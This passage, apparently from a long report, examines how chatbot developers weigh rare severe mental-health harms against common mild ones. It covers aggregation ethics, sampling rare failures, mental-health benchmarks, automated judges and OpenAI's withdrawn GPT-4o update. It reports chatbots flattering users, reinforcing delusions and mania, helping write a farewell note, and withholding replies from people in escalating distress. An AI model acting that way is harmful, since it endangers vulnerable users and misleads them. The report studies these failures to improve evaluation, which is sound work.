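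The same chain of comparisons connects the chatbot's two faults. Suppose it is always worse for three times as many people to suffer half as large a loss. Sixteen such steps lead from 100 people losing half a year each to 4.3 billion people losing about four minutes each, which must then be worse than the severe fault. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting one of the steps or denying that the last outcome must be worse than the first if each is worse than the one before. Norcross was writing for consequentialists, who judge actions by how good or bad the resulting state of the world is and will find both responses hard to accept. Voorhoeve can accept every step as a choice between two options because, in his view, which harms count depends on what else is at stake in that choice.

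That dependence causes a problem, because adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the first two. In one of Voorhoeve's examples, preventing a billion people from each losing a finger takes priority over preventing a thousand people from becoming paraplegic. If we could also choose to save one person's life, the fingers would no longer count, because losing a finger is too minor to compete with a death. We should then prevent the paraplegia, even though we will not save the life either. A developer who followed this rule might have to reorder two faults after learning of a third that it was never going to fix.

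Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. You may keep your spare room empty unless a friend to whom you owe a stay asks for it. You may still turn the friend away to take in an asylum seeker, so the request changes what you may do even if you never grant it. This shows that the pattern is not absurd, though it is awkward for anyone maintaining a ranked list. The philosopher Joe Horton adds that some versions of limited aggregation can reverse their verdicts when two choices are combined into one, so a company might get different priorities by reviewing its faults together than one at a time. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, disputes that this refutes the view.

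Uncertainty is a bigger practical difficulty. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* gives an example in which a patient has a 99% chance of dying without treatment, and there is a 10% chance that a billion other people will get headaches. Saving the life is worth 1,000,000 and preventing a headache is worth 1, but the headaches count for nothing if the patient's life is at stake. The expected value of treating the patient is 990,000. The headaches matter only in the 1% of cases where the patient was never going to die, but with a billion people at risk, preventing them still has an expected value of 1,000,000. Someone who combined limited aggregation with ordinary expected values would therefore prevent the headaches rather than treat the patient.

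Lazar proposes instead to ask how much risk a person would have to accept to prevent a given amount of serious harm to others. A user would surely have to give up five minutes to prevent 100 people from probably losing half a year, so on this approach the mild losses would still be left out of the sum even if there were a little doubt about the severe fault.

### Protecting the worst-hit first

A stricter rule is to help whoever would be worst off, known as maximin. For a company that measures harm by group, the nearest equivalent is to find the group with the highest average loss and reduce that loss first:

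worst-group risk = largest value of (total loss in group / number of people in group)

The argument for maximin is that the developer can defend the decision to the person with the strongest complaint. In the example, the 100 people each lose half a year and everyone else loses 0.00001 of a year, so the severe fault comes first. But it would still come first if it affected only one person and 10 million people each lost five months to the mild fault. Maximin also requires saving one life rather than preventing any number of cases of paraplegia, whereas 68% of people in the online survey thought enough such cases could outweigh a death.

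The answer also depends on how the company groups its users. If it puts the 100 people in their own group, their average loss is half a year. If it includes them in a group of more than 5 million users in which no one else loses anything, the average loss falls below 0.00001 years and the mild fault ranks higher.

Conditional value at risk, a measure that banks use for large losses, does not require named groups. The developer ranks all users by how much they lose and takes the average among the worst-hit share, α:

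conditional value at risk = total loss of the worst-hit α*N* people / α*N*

With 10 million users and α at 1%, the tail contains 100,000 people. If the developer leaves the severe fault in place, their average loss is 50 / 100,000, or 0.0005 of a year. If it leaves the mild fault, their average loss is 0.00001 of a year, so it should fix the severe one. A wider tail averages the severe harm over more people. At α of about 50% the two faults tie, and at 100% the measure is the average burden. There is no obvious reason to choose 1% over 5%. Within the tail, harms still add up as before, so 100 people losing half a year count the same as 100,000 people losing four hours.

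The rules differ most in how large the mild loss must be before the mild fault comes first:

| Rule | Fix first | Mild fault comes first if each person loses more than |
|---|---|---|
| Total burden | Mild | 2.6 minutes |
| Priority to the worse off, *k* = 1 | Mild | 3.6 minutes |
| Priority to the worse off, *k* = 3 | Severe | 7.9 minutes |
| Average loss in the worst-hit 1% | Severe | 4.4 hours |
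| Limited aggregation | Severe | Perhaps weeks or months |
| Worst-hit group | Severe | Half a year |

No developer can tell a loss of three minutes from one of eight, so total burden and prioritarianism do not give a usable answer. The other three rules put the severe fault first, and would still do so if the estimate of five minutes were ten times too low. This seems a good reason to fix the severe fault first, but it would no longer hold if the loss to each user were clearly large. For example, the disputed weight of 0.13 for low-risk gamblers amounts to a loss of about seven weeks a year. At that level, there would be a strong case under most of these rules for putting 10 million people first.

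### Prospects beforehand or outcomes afterwards

Rose's population measures raise a further question, because they reduce each person's small risk of a grave harm, such as an early death, rather than a mild harm. Suppose the chatbot's mild fault is like this too, and instead of taking five minutes from every user, it gives each of the 10 million users a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing half a year. Each user's expected loss is still 0.00001 and the total is still 100, but about 200 people will end up losing half a year. If the developer judges by these outcomes, it should now fix this fault, because 200 people losing half a year is worse than 100 people losing it. It might still fix the severe fault if it judges by people's prospects beforehand, because if it already knows who the 100 victims of that fault will be, each of them has a far stronger complaint than anyone with a 1 in 50,000 risk.

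Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks this conflict explains why people find Rose so hard to accept. His *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes an epidemiologist who gave a talk in favour of population strategies, then complained that the police had fined a friend for driving just over 80 instead of going after "boy-racers". His *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014) traces the conflict to two plausible principles, that we should save the greater number and that we should save those most at risk. He argues that judging by prospects captures many of our intuitions about Rose's cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

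The best argument for judging by each person's prospects is a vaccine case from the philosopher Johann Frick, discussed in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves all of them but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of being unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health, a child's expected wellbeing is 8 out of 10 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Anyone who cared only about one child, whichever child it was, would therefore choose the second vaccine. But about a thousand children would then die, so someone who looked only at the worst outcome would have to choose the first.

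Rüger rejects the argument with another case. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot one of them dead or slightly injure the other 25, lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is the one who would die, you should spare Zeta and accept the injuries. If the boxes are painted so that you can't see who is inside, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who would be shot. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is then 9.62 if the villain shoots that one person and 9.52 if he injures the other 25, so judging by prospects, you should let one hostage die. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should change what you ought to do.

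A chatbot company is in much the same position, because some of its users are already vulnerable and it does not know which. If it judged risks by each user's prospects, a better classifier could make an acceptable risk unacceptable without changing what happens to anybody. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) proposes discounting a complaint only for objective chance, not for our ignorance. On that view, a user who is certain to come to harm would have a full complaint even if the company could not identify them.

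Judging by outcomes also has a serious problem, because almost everything that millions of people do will eventually kill someone. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a day-long headache. If five million people do so, about five will die. Lazar makes the same point about driving to the shop for popcorn. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that rules against adding up effects across people can be extended to ordinary conduct that puts others at risk. Applied strictly to outcomes, such a rule would forbid any chatbot feature that slightly pleases millions of people and contributes to one death.

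Judging by outcomes can also give different answers depending on whether the potential victim is known to exist. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares firing a gun that has a one-in-six chance of going off at a real person with destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska argues that if forced to choose, we should destroy the box, because we owe a justification to actual people and the box may be empty. A company could use this reasoning to put known victims ahead of speculative ones, although anyone in the box would suffer the same harm as the person shot.

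When a population measure would save more lives than a rescue, the case for it is fairly strong. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, discusses Tony Hope's thought experiment about a trapped miner. If 100 people join the rescue, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, but if 100,000 join, each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance. Every rescuer would prefer the larger party, but about ten of them would die to save one miner. Hope concluded that we overlook these deaths because each person's risk is so small. Kelleher objects that the rescuers take on a new risk, while a health service that pays for treatment instead of prevention only leaves people with the risk they already had.

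Kelleher still sides with prevention. Norman Daniels had imagined five tablets that could either save Alice, who will otherwise die, or protect five people who each have a 1 in 5 chance of dying. One expected death is at stake either way, and Daniels would save Alice because she is worse off. Kelleher instead imagines two automated firing squads. One will shoot its only prisoner, and the other will shoot one of a thousand prisoners at random. There seems to be no reason to stop one rather than the other. If so, the concentration of risk on one person should not break a tie, let alone outweigh a larger number of deaths.

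Kelleher's conclusion supports making a chatbot slightly safer for everyone to prevent more deaths. It does not show that many slight losses of judgement outweigh a few deaths, because it is about preventing more deaths rather than fewer.

### What else should count?

The rules so far treat harms of the same size alike. Norcross tested whether other facts matter by asking why people accept traffic deaths but refuse to let one person die to spare many others a headache. Most people don't think the United States is obliged to set a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour, even though it would save many American lives and the main benefit of driving faster is convenience.

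Whether the product caused the harm is probably the most important of these facts. Most people think it worse to injure someone than to fail to help. A chatbot might, for example, worsen a suicidal crisis or fail to ease one. Norcross argues that causing harm can be worse than failing to prevent it only by some finite factor, since otherwise it would be worse to kill one person than to let everyone die. Even a finite factor can change the answer, because if the chatbot causes the severe harm but only fails to prevent the mild one, any factor above two makes the severe fault's 50 years count for more than the mild fault's 100. If the chatbot causes both, the factor applies to both and doesn't affect the comparison.

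Permanent harms already have a larger burden because they last longer, so giving them extra weight for that reason would count their duration twice. But a harm that can be undone also gives the developer a second chance. If the mild fault does its damage evenly over a year and the developer fixes it after six months, half of the loss never happens. Because a death can't be undone, there is reason to deal with possible deaths first when the estimates are poor.

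Consent matters less than it seems. Drivers choose the risk of driving, but Norcross points out that cars also kill children, and that many adults have no other way to reach a shop or a doctor. Children use chatbots too, and someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to judge the risk. An adult who knowingly uses a flattering chatbot has less reason to complain. Most people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the flattering version, but that does not mean they agreed to its effects.

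It also matters whether the people who bear the risk share the benefits. Suppose a chatbot's warm manner gives each user a benefit worth 0.0001 of a healthy year, or about 53 minutes, but causes one user in 100,000 to lose half a healthy year. For a typical user, the benefit is 20 times the expected loss, and the company can say that the feature was in that user's interest. But if a user with a history of psychosis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same harm, the expected loss is five times the benefit. The company can't give that person the same justification, however large the total benefit to everybody else. Even if a risk is justified, the company may owe something to the people it harms. Endörfer (2025) takes up this question in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, for people who suffer severe harm, through no fault of their own, from activities that benefit society.

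## How can an evaluation measure harm that few users meet?

Any rule for weighing harms requires an estimate of how often a chatbot fails the people it could hurt most. Reading a random sample of conversations is a poor way to get this estimate when the harm is rare. Suppose that 0.15% of conversations are with someone at high risk of suicide and that the chatbot handles 2% of those badly. Then only about one conversation in 33,000 contains a failure. Someone who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 3% chance of finding a failure and a 22% chance of seeing no high-risk conversations at all.

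### Sampling where the harm is

An evaluation that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* conversations contain no failures, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 conversations, that limit is about 0.3%. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could still fail about 300,000 times a day at that rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 33,000 would take about 100,000 conversations without a failure.

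Testers can do much better by oversampling, or deliberately taking more high-risk conversations than a random sample would contain. These conversations form a stratum, a subgroup that the testers sample and report separately. One in 50 of them goes wrong, so 1,000 should contain about 20 failures, enough to put the failure rate between roughly 1.2% and 3.1%. To detect reliably that a new version had halved the rate to 1%, testers would need about 2,300 high-risk conversations with each version. They would have to sample about 1.5 million conversations with each version at random to get that many.

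Oversampling distorts the overall failure rate, but testers can correct for this by weighting each stratum by its share of real conversations:

overall rate = sum of (stratum's share of conversations × failure rate in stratum)

Testers might find 20 failures in 1,000 high-risk conversations and none in 1,000 others. If high-risk conversations are 0.15% of the total, they add 0.0015 × 0.02, or 0.003%, to the overall failure rate. By the rule of three, the other conversations could add as much as 0.3%, a hundred times as much. The testers have learned a lot about high-risk conversations but very little about the overall rate. This matters for a harm that could happen to anybody, but not for one that only happens to people in a crisis.

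Chatbot behaviour that mildly harms many users is usually much easier to sample. If a chatbot flatters users in 10% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 conversations is enough to measure that rate to within about two percentage points. A developer can therefore use a modest random sample for the common faults and put most of its effort into oversampling for the rare ones.

In practice, testers have to find the high-risk conversations with a classifier, which makes mistakes. If the classifier flags 1% of all conversations and catches 80% of the high-risk ones, then only 12% of the flagged conversations are high-risk. About one in 420 flagged conversations contains a failure, which is still 80 times the rate in a random sample. But the high-risk conversations that the classifier misses are scattered among the unflagged ones, where only one in 165,000 contains a failure. An evaluation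 that relies on the flag will almost never find them. Sampling more conversations that scored just below the cut-off would help if most of the missed ones scored in that range.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Some researchers try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. A chatbot's replies vary, so the same message might get a good reply 9,999 times and a bad one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a bad reply to each test message, then uses the highest probabilities to predict how high they would get among many more messages. For example, if the riskiest of 100 messages has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a bad reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the riskiest of 10,000 may have a chance of about 1 in 100. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics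 that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

The researchers tried this on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, and they think it would extend to billions of messages. A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), applied the same theory to 309 harmful requests, each phrased in 25 ways. It used a random 30% of the 7,725 messages to predict the worst results among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the test was fairly easy because the random split meant that almost every request in the larger set also appeared in the smaller one in different words.

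Both forecasts assume that future messages will resemble the test messages. The 2025 researchers did not study what happens when the messages differ, and they suggest drawing test messages from past use or a small trial release. Test messages chosen this way would still miss any kind of user who was not in the sample. A forecast about single messages is also of little use for assessing a delusion that a chatbot confirms bit by bit over an evening. Even if we know that at least one message will probably get a terrible reply, we still don't know how many people will be harmed.

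### Which users do the tests include?

A new model has no past users, so developers mostly test it on invented conversations, and someone must choose which users to invent. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests only for suicide risk. A language model plays 100 characters, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. A second model judges each conversation using up to 35 questions that clinicians helped write. It separately rates whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, is supportive, and stays within the limits of what an AI should do. Each conversation starts afresh, so the test can't show what happens when a chatbot remembers months of earlier ones.

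*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) covers suicide and self-harm more broadly, including self-injury without suicidal intent and crises involving psychosis or eating disorders. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 short conversations in English and approved a weighted list of criteria for a good reply in each one. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%.

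Nearly all the models were good at avoiding harmful statements and moralising, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming a crisis. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians wanted, although models did offer some route to human help in 94.5% of a sample of these conversations. A test that only checked for harmful replies would have missed these omissions. One model returned no reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, compared with 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have passed all of these missing replies.

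Two other evaluations include people who are losing touch with reality. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, covering suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours it measured. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write a farewell note, as ChatGPT had done for Sophie Rottenberg.

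Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built a test called SIM-VAIL to find out which users get the worst replies. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each of the resulting 30 kinds of user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, whose behaviour was scored from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. Of the five vulnerabilities, psychosis and mania drew the most concerning behaviour and obsessive-compulsive disorder the least. The chatbots did better with psychologically healthy users who wanted the same things. The researchers think the greatest danger comes when normally supportive behaviour reinforces a particular vulnerability, for instance when a chatbot shares the excitement of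 someone in a manic episode.

Concerning behaviour also increased as the conversations went on, but the researchers had told the model playing the user to try to provoke a failure, so some of the increase may be due to growing pressure from the simulated user.

Some tests include less obvious cases. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that, in tests by the company Mpathic, six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. One of Mpathic's tests covers eating disorders, including users who describe their symptoms as dieting, fitness or self-discipline.

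OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about more ordinary conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI's test has 1,215 invented conversations in 19 languages, which range from everyday problems to emergencies and include teenagers and carers as users.

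| Test | Users it covers | Some of the users it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues' VERA-MH | People at different levels of suicide risk | People whose main problem is psychosis or mania |
| Rein and colleagues' DistressBench | People in suicide and self-harm crises | People who write in other languages or live outside the United States |
| Transluce's evaluation | People with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania | People who are not in crisis |
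| Weilnhammer and colleagues' SIM-VAIL | People with one of five vulnerabilities, and healthy controls | People with eating disorders or addictions |
| OpenAI's MentalHealthBench | People with mental health concerns, from everyday to emergency | People asking about something else, such as work or voting |

All five score individual conversations, so none can detect harm that builds up over months. Most of the conversations are also short, with at most five user messages in DistressBench and ten in SIM-VAIL. Rein and colleagues separately collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people deliberately pushed one small model to misbehave. The model misbehaved in 18, most often by flattering the user. Because people were trying to cause misbehavior, these conversations can't show how often it happens, but they do show that short tests leave out important misbehavior.

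### Rates on hard tests are not rates in real use

Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so its 2–36% range is not the share of real deluded users whose delusions new chatbots reinforce. To estimate that share, someone would have to weight each type of simulated user by how common it is in real use, as testers do with a group they have oversampled.

Running more conversations with the same users does not solve this problem. Transluce ran about 650 conversations with the average model variant, or about four with each of its 157 simulated users. If a model never failed in 650 conversations, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.5%, but only for conversations with these users. Even if they were a random sample of people in crisis, the model could still fail up to about 1.9% of such people (3/157).

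OpenAI keeps its tests hard enough that its models do not score near 100%. If it replaces easy conversations with harder ones, the failure rate can rise even as the chatbot improves.

One might still hope that a model which fails half as often on a hard test will also fail half as often in real use. OpenAI's results for an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 allow a rough check, because it estimated the change both on its tests and in real conversations. Here a failure is any reply that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines:

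| Type of conversation | Failures on the hard test, before and after | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test predicted the improvement well for suicide and self-harm but overstated it for the other two categories. For psychosis and mania, 11% of the earlier failures remained after the update on the test, compared with about 35% in real use. This may be because OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to score the test, so the model learned to handle conversations like those in the test best. Part of the difference may also be error, because the estimates for real use depend on software that detects rare conversations imperfectly.

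Hard tests remain useful for finding faults and comparing models under the same conditions, but those conditions may differ from the ones users face. Most evaluations test models through the API, the interface for software developers, rather than the consumer app, which may add its own safeguards. Transluce compared the two and found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners showing where to get help. It could not do this for older models such as GPT-4o, which the apps no longer offer, so its figures for them may differ from what people experienced at the time.

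### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Simulated users have become fairly convincing. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate exchanges from their test. The clinicians thought 44% read as genuine, 36% were broadly plausible and only 1% were clearly artificial. Bentley, Belli and colleagues reported mixed ratings for an earlier version of VERA-MH in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Early simulated users in that project wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers later told the model playing the users to match each character's style and to leave when it stopped getting anything useful. Many conversations then ended in apparent frustration.

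A simulated user who writes convincing messages may still not react to replies as a real person would. In DistressBench, users' messages are fixed in advance, so the user continues the same way whether the first reply is excellent or terrible. This makes models easy to compare but leaves out any effect the chatbot has on the user. VERA-MH lets the user react, but the reactions are a language model's prediction of what a suicidal person would do. In SIM-VAIL, the user's reactions are meant to make the chatbot fail, an aim few real users have.

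Researchers sometimes check simulated users with psychological questionnaires. In Juneja and Lomidze (2026), *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, a model playing people with depression, anxiety and other conditions scored in the severe or clinical range on the matching questionnaires. This is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because a model told to play a depressed person can easily guess how such a person would answer.

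Comparing simulated conversations with real ones is a better check. Transluce used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Companies could also test whether changes predicted from simulations match those that follow in real use. The figures for GPT-5 roughly allow this comparison. A simulation that repeatedly predicted these changes correctly would deserve more trust than one that only looked realistic.

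### Can automated judges stand in for clinicians?

Nobody can pay clinicians to read 50,000 conversations for every new model, so most of these tests use language models as judges. By the usual measures, the judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another:

| Test | Agreement between clinicians | Agreement between judge and clinicians | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH, earlier version | 0.77 | 0.81 | Krippendorff's alpha |
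| DistressBench | 0.64 | 0.73 | Cohen's kappa |
| SIM-VAIL | 0.41 | 0.49 | Correlation |

All three measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, but their values cannot be compared between rows. The judge seems to do slightly better than a clinician in every row, though this does not mean that it has better judgement. For VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues compared the judge with the consensus of three clinicians, which is less erratic than any one of them. The DistressBench judge is a majority vote of three models.

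Raters may also agree closely because they were trained to apply the same rules. The six clinicians who rated VERA-MH conversations all worked for Spring Health, which led VERA-MH's development, and had practised using the scoring guide. Agreement was much lower in SIM-VAIL, where clinicians rated how concerning a single exchange was. In OpenAI's reviews, experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to mark where in a conversation a model's replies became unsafe, their agreement was barely above chance, and the researchers dropped that analysis. An automated judge can't be validated on a question that clinicians answer inconsistently.

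Agreement among the judge models is even weaker evidence. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that three judges from different companies ranked 20 models almost identically, and in SIM-VAIL, two judges' overall scores had a correlation of 0.91. But models trained on similar text may share blind spots, such as a preference for long replies. In DistressBench, longer replies scored higher, and a simple adjustment for length moved the top model to seventh place. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line and making a safety plan both take words.

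A judge model may also give better scores to its own maker's models. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Anthropic's models both to play the users and to judge the replies, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02. When OpenAI's GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9. That was still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, although that score came from the Anthropic judge.

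Rare failures make even a good judge's mistakes important. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad replies but also marks 1% of good ones as bad. In a random sample with one real failure in 33,000 conversations, it would raise about 330 false alarms for each real failure. In a sample of 1,000 high-risk conversations with 20 real failures, it would report about 26, of which 10 are false. Testers can correct the second result if they know how often the judge errs:

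true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *s* is the share of bad replies that the judge catches and *f* is the share of good replies that it wrongly marks as bad. With a reported rate of 2.6%, the formula gives the true rate of 2%. If *f* were 2% instead of 1%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate below 0.8%. Testers therefore need clinicians to check many of the replies that the judge passed as well as those it failed. For the rarest failures, clinicians should read every conversation that the judge marks as bad.

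### A good reply is not yet a good outcome

ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg the kind of advice that most of these tests require, and she still died. Another person might get a terrible reply and ignore it. A chatbot's reply is an intermediate result, and medical researchers have learned to be wary of relying on such results. The drug clofibrate, for example, lowered cholesterol as intended but seems to have increased deaths overall.

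Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that companies cannot detect psychological harm in individual replies, because it depends on the person and may develop over many conversations. An affectionate remark may be harmless to most people but deepen one person's dependence. They propose that companies instead monitor chatbots and count behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. They chose eight behaviours, four of which are false claims to have consciousness, a life history, a body or emotions. The others are encouraging attachment, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising always to agree with the user, and helping to violate someone else's privacy.

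They trained software to find these behaviours using 47,062 replies, most of them from conversations designed to provoke one of the eight. Their best system first runs a filter that needs little computation, then uses a language model to check the suspicious replies. On replies that a person had labelled, an average of 86% of the behaviours it flagged were real, and it found 76% of those present. The behaviours were unusually common in this sample, so more of the flags would be false in ordinary use. In one large collection of real conversations, the filter cut calls to the language model by 97.1%, which reduces computation enough to make continuous monitoring of a chatbot practical.

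Akpinar and colleagues applied the system to conversations from earlier research on delusions and found that several of the behaviours often appeared in the same reply. The behaviours also persisted from one reply to the next far more than chance would predict. A company that counted only bad replies would therefore overestimate how many people had received them. It should also count the users affected and how many of them encountered the behaviour repeatedly.

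Akpinar and colleagues avoid calling these behaviours harm. Nobody yet knows how much each one raises a person's risk of dependence or delusion, or whether some raise it at all. A company could test this by randomly giving some users a version of the chatbot that does less of the behaviour. Scores for crisis support are similarly uncertain. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their score matches clinicians' overall opinion of a reply, and do not claim it predicts what happens to users.

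Failure rates alone don't let a developer compare rare, severe harms with widespread, mild ones. A 2% failure rate with suicidal users and a 10% rate of flattery both measure how often a chatbot replies badly, but not how much harm those replies cause. To compare the harms, the developer has to estimate how often each kind of reply harms someone and how badly. For now, both estimates would be mostly guesswork, so an evaluation should report the rates separately instead of hiding the guesses in a combined score.

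### Averages that hide a failing group

Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika, a companion app, with simulated users who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or who identified as incels (men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner). Overall, 15.2% of the app's replies were harmful, but the rate was 62.5% when a user with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food they had eaten, 56.2% when a user with post-traumatic stress disorder talked about using drugs or alcohol, and 31.2% when an incel talked about violence. The overall rate alone would not show that most replies were harmful in two of these situations.

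Figures for such small groups are imprecise. Juneja and Lomidze limited each scenario to about 15 exchanges per user, so the 62.5% may come from only 10 harmful replies out of 16. If so, the true rate could be from about 35% to 85%. Even the low end is far above the average, which is a good reason to test more conversations of this kind.

The average score on a general test can also hide poor performance on a whole subject. Only 610 of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's broad test of medical advice, concern mental health. A model that scored 50% on those and 90% on the rest would average about 85%.

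Averages become most misleading when a developer compares a new version with an old one. This invented report covers 5,000 test conversations:

| Stratum | Share of real conversations | Tested | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) | Old version's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning | 0.15% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% (1.2–3.1%) | 2% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% (27–33%) | 15% |
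| Relationship advice | 5% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% (2.9–5.4%) | 5% |
| Everything else | 94.78% | 2,000 | 0 | 0% (0–0.15%) | 0% |

The new version fails twice as many people with possible psychosis or mania, which means about 10,500 more failures a day if there are 100 million conversations a day. Yet the overall failure rate, weighted by real use, has fallen from 0.26% to 0.22%, which makes the new version look safer. An unweighted average of the test results would have risen from 4.4% to 7.2%, but only because the testers included so many conversations with people in this group. With fewer of them, that average could have fallen too.

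A report in this form lets readers see which group's results got worse and how certain that finding is. It should also separate serious failures from minor ones. Belli and colleagues do this by publishing a grid for each model instead of a single score. For each of the five skills they test, the grid shows how often the model followed best practice, did something suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, or did something with high potential for harm. The report should count missing replies separately, because giving no reply may be safe when someone asks how to hurt themselves but dangerous when someone asks for help.

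Reporting a group's scores separately can still mislead if the scoring criteria are wrong for that group. In DistressBench, models did about equally well with users under 18 (70.7%) and adults (71.0%). But the criteria for young users mostly covered the same resources as the criteria for adults, so the result does not show that the models gave advice suited to a child.

Adding more strata leaves fewer conversations in each, and some will seem to get worse by chance. If a developer tests 50 strata at the usual 5% significance level, about two or three will appear to have changed even when nothing has. The developer can limit this by choosing a small number of strata in advance, based on where severe harm is most plausible, and by running fresh conversations for any stratum that seems to have got worse.

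## What test results should hold back a release?

A developer that has measured failures in each stratum still has to decide which results should stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly because test users liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much.

### The GPT-4o update

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its model update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

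Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The results of both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it in its release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested replies about suicide and health. The company released the model because of the positive reaction in the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

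An A/B test of this kind was unlikely to detect a rare severe harm. Suppose 100,000 people try the new version for a week. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 150 of them will show signs of suicidal planning. If the old version fails 2% of such people and the new one fails 4%, the new version will produce about six failures where the old one would have produced three, a difference that could easily be chance. The full release reached far more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

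Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing this even when A/B results look good, based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements if necessary. Such evidence matters because OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so no numerical threshold could have blocked the update for sycophancy.

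### Why average approval is an unsafe criterion

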